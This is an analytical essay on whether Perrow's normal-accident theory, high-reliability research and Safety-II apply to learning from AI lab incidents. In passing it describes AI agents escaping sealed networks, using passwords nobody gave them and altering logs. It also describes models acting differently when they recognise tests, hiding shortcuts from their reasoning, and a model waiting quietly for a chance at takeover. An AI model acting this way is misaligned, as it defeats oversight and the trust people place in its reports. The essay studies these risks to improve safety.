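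### Are some accidents inevitable?

Learning from past accidents would help little if every serious accident came from a new combination of faults. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument after the Three Mile Island accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984, he identified two features that make a major accident almost inevitable in some systems.

*Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't foresee. *Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since an office can lose a form for a few days without disrupting the rest of the university. A nuclear reactor has both features, and so, arguably, does a network where more than a thousand AI agents read and act on one another's messages.

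Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, because each safeguard adds another part that can interact with the rest. He thought society should give up nuclear power.

The accident at Three Mile Island supports Perrow's view in one respect, because the indicator light that misled the operators had been added to fix an earlier problem. It also supports his critics, because much the same combination of faults had already occurred at Davis-Besse.

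The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley, who from the mid-1980s studied air traffic control, a large electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They used the term *high-reliability organisations* for these organisations, which did dangerous, complicated work under time pressure with very few serious accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), said the researchers assumed that a well-designed organisation can compensate for the weaknesses of the people in it.

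The organisations kept backups, trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. They also shifted who was in charge as conditions changed. On an aircraft carrier, rank matters a lot in routine work, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing.

This research shows that some organisations have managed dangerous work well for long periods. It doesn't establish which of their habits were responsible, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Sagan later examined close calls with American nuclear weapons and concluded that they fitted Perrow's theory better. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* criticises both schools and calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what engineers can do.

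Neither theory is easy to refute. Supporters of high-reliability theory can say that an organisation had stopped being a high-reliability organisation before its disaster, and followers of Perrow can say that a complex, tightly coupled system that has run safely for forty years will still have an accident eventually.

### Learning from work that goes well

Another objection is that people who study only failures ignore nearly everything that happens. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and others use the name *Safety-I* for the traditional approach of finding what went wrong and trying to prevent it. Under *Safety-II*, investigators also ask how people usually succeed even though instructions are incomplete, equipment breaks and time is short.

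Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent tests in a year and has trouble with 40. A Safety-I review studies the 40. A Safety-II review might watch some ordinary tests and discover that one engineer always tries to open a public website before she starts, to check that the test network is cut off from the internet. No procedure mentions this check and her team doesn't know it relies on it, but it is the reason the team has never run a test with the connection open. The team will lose this safeguard if she moves to another job.

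Ordinary work may also be dangerous and have avoided an accident only by luck. An observer might admire how quickly a team launches its tests without realising that everyone skips a check. Incidents help investigators tell useful shortcuts from risky ones, so they need evidence from incidents as well as from ordinary work. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, written by researchers who had analysed more than 60,000 incident reports, suggests that reporting systems could also collect examples of excellent work. A laboratory could do this by adding a question to its incident form about what someone did to stop the incident from being worse.

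### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI changes faster than any of the fields that developed these practices. Airlines flew the Boeing 727 for decades, so a lesson about its cockpit stayed useful for years. A laboratory may replace a model within months, and what it learned about that model's behavior may not apply to the next one. Lessons about networks, passwords and whom to call last longer, and those would have prevented much of the trouble in 2026. Still, a laboratory has to retest every fix with each new model.

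Rivalry is another obstacle, because AI companies have less reason than nuclear utilities to warn one another. The surgeons who seemed to benefit from others' failures worked in the same hospital, where they could hear what had happened. A researcher at one AI company usually learns about a failure at another only if that company publishes it. Rivalry makes this kind of learning slower and less reliable but does not prevent it. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

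The AI field also has no agreed description of normal operation. A pilot who should be at 5,000 feet and is at 4,600 knows that something is wrong. If an AI agent reads files in a neighbouring folder to finish its task, engineers may disagree about whether that was resourceful or a breach. Sidhu and colleagues list more basic unsettled questions, such as whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many copies of a model.

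This problem is partly solvable. Reports of blood transfusion errors had clear definitions because giving someone the wrong blood type is unmistakably an error. AI laboratories could start with events that are nearly as clear, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed network, using a password nobody gave it, or altering a log.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which an aircraft wing can't do. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. People had programmed the cars to cheat, but a model might learn to do so in training without anyone intending it.

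If a model can do this, a laboratory can't fully trust its own evidence that a repair worked, which is why Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute could disagree about whether newer models had improved. Training against a fault can also hide it. Google reported in October 2026 that after it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned fewer of the shortcuts it took. Laboratories can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and can favour repairs that don't depend on how the model behaves, such as a network with no route out.

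The most serious difference concerns the largest possible harms, because learning from failure requires survivors who can investigate and try again. Interest in high-reliability organisations came partly from groups where "the first error was the last trial", a phrase quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*. Many AI safety researchers worry that a system could escape human control for good, or help someone kill a large part of humanity, and no post-mortem would prevent a repeat of either.

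Near misses can warn of a catastrophe only if they share its causes. BP's falling injury rate gave no warning of the Texas City explosion. Similarly, a laboratory might eliminate careless escapes and learn nothing about a model that was waiting for a better opportunity. A model capable of a successful takeover might never make a clumsy attempt that people could study.

### Where AI has an advantage

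AI laboratories can keep much more complete records than hospitals, because they can save every action an agent takes, including in runs where nothing goes wrong. Since they know how many runs took place, they can calculate how often a given event happens. When staff discover a new kind of incident, they can search millions of old transcripts for similar ones. They can also rerun the agent from the moment before a mistake with one detail changed.

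A repair can also spread unusually fast. A hospital that wants its nurses to work differently has to persuade each of them, but a company that retrains a model changes every copy it runs. This uniformity also makes failures more dangerous. One pilot's bad habit usually stays with that pilot, while thousands of copies of a model may share a weakness and fail because of it on the same day.

These records would let laboratories test whether the practices work, which hospitals and airlines seldom did. For example, a company with twelve teams running agent tests could introduce blameless reviews in two more randomly chosen teams each month, until all twelve had them after six months. Auditors who didn't know which teams had started would search every team's logs for repeat incidents rather than rely on reports. With only twelve teams, the company would detect only a large effect, and engineers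 would talk to colleagues on other teams, which could blur the comparison. Several companies could learn more by pooling their results.

### What each side concludes

People who accept these differences can still disagree about what to do. Wei and Heim use Perrow's theory to argue for incident reporting. If severe incidents are inevitable in complex AI systems, and tests before release can't catch every problem, society needs a good way to learn from the failures that get through. On this view, now is a good time to practise, because most failures are still small enough to study.

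Perrow instead concluded from the same premise that if a technology will eventually have a catastrophic accident that nobody could recover from, people should not build it, or should build only versions whose failures they could survive. Someone who applies this to AI might add that incident reports can do harm, because publishing careful post-mortems makes a company look as though it has the danger under control.

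The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because each is strongest for a different size of accident. An agent that breaks into a website does limited damage, and the company can learn from the incident. Nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone, so before a laboratory goes ahead with work that could cause one, it needs convincing evidence of safety beyond a good record with smaller incidents.

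The remaining dispute is mostly about how often small failures predict large ones. Laboratories could record, for each serious incident, whether a smaller one with the same cause came before it. But such links are easy to find in hindsight, so a fairer test is for staff to list each quarter which near misses they think could lead to something worse, and how, and then check the next serious incident against the list.
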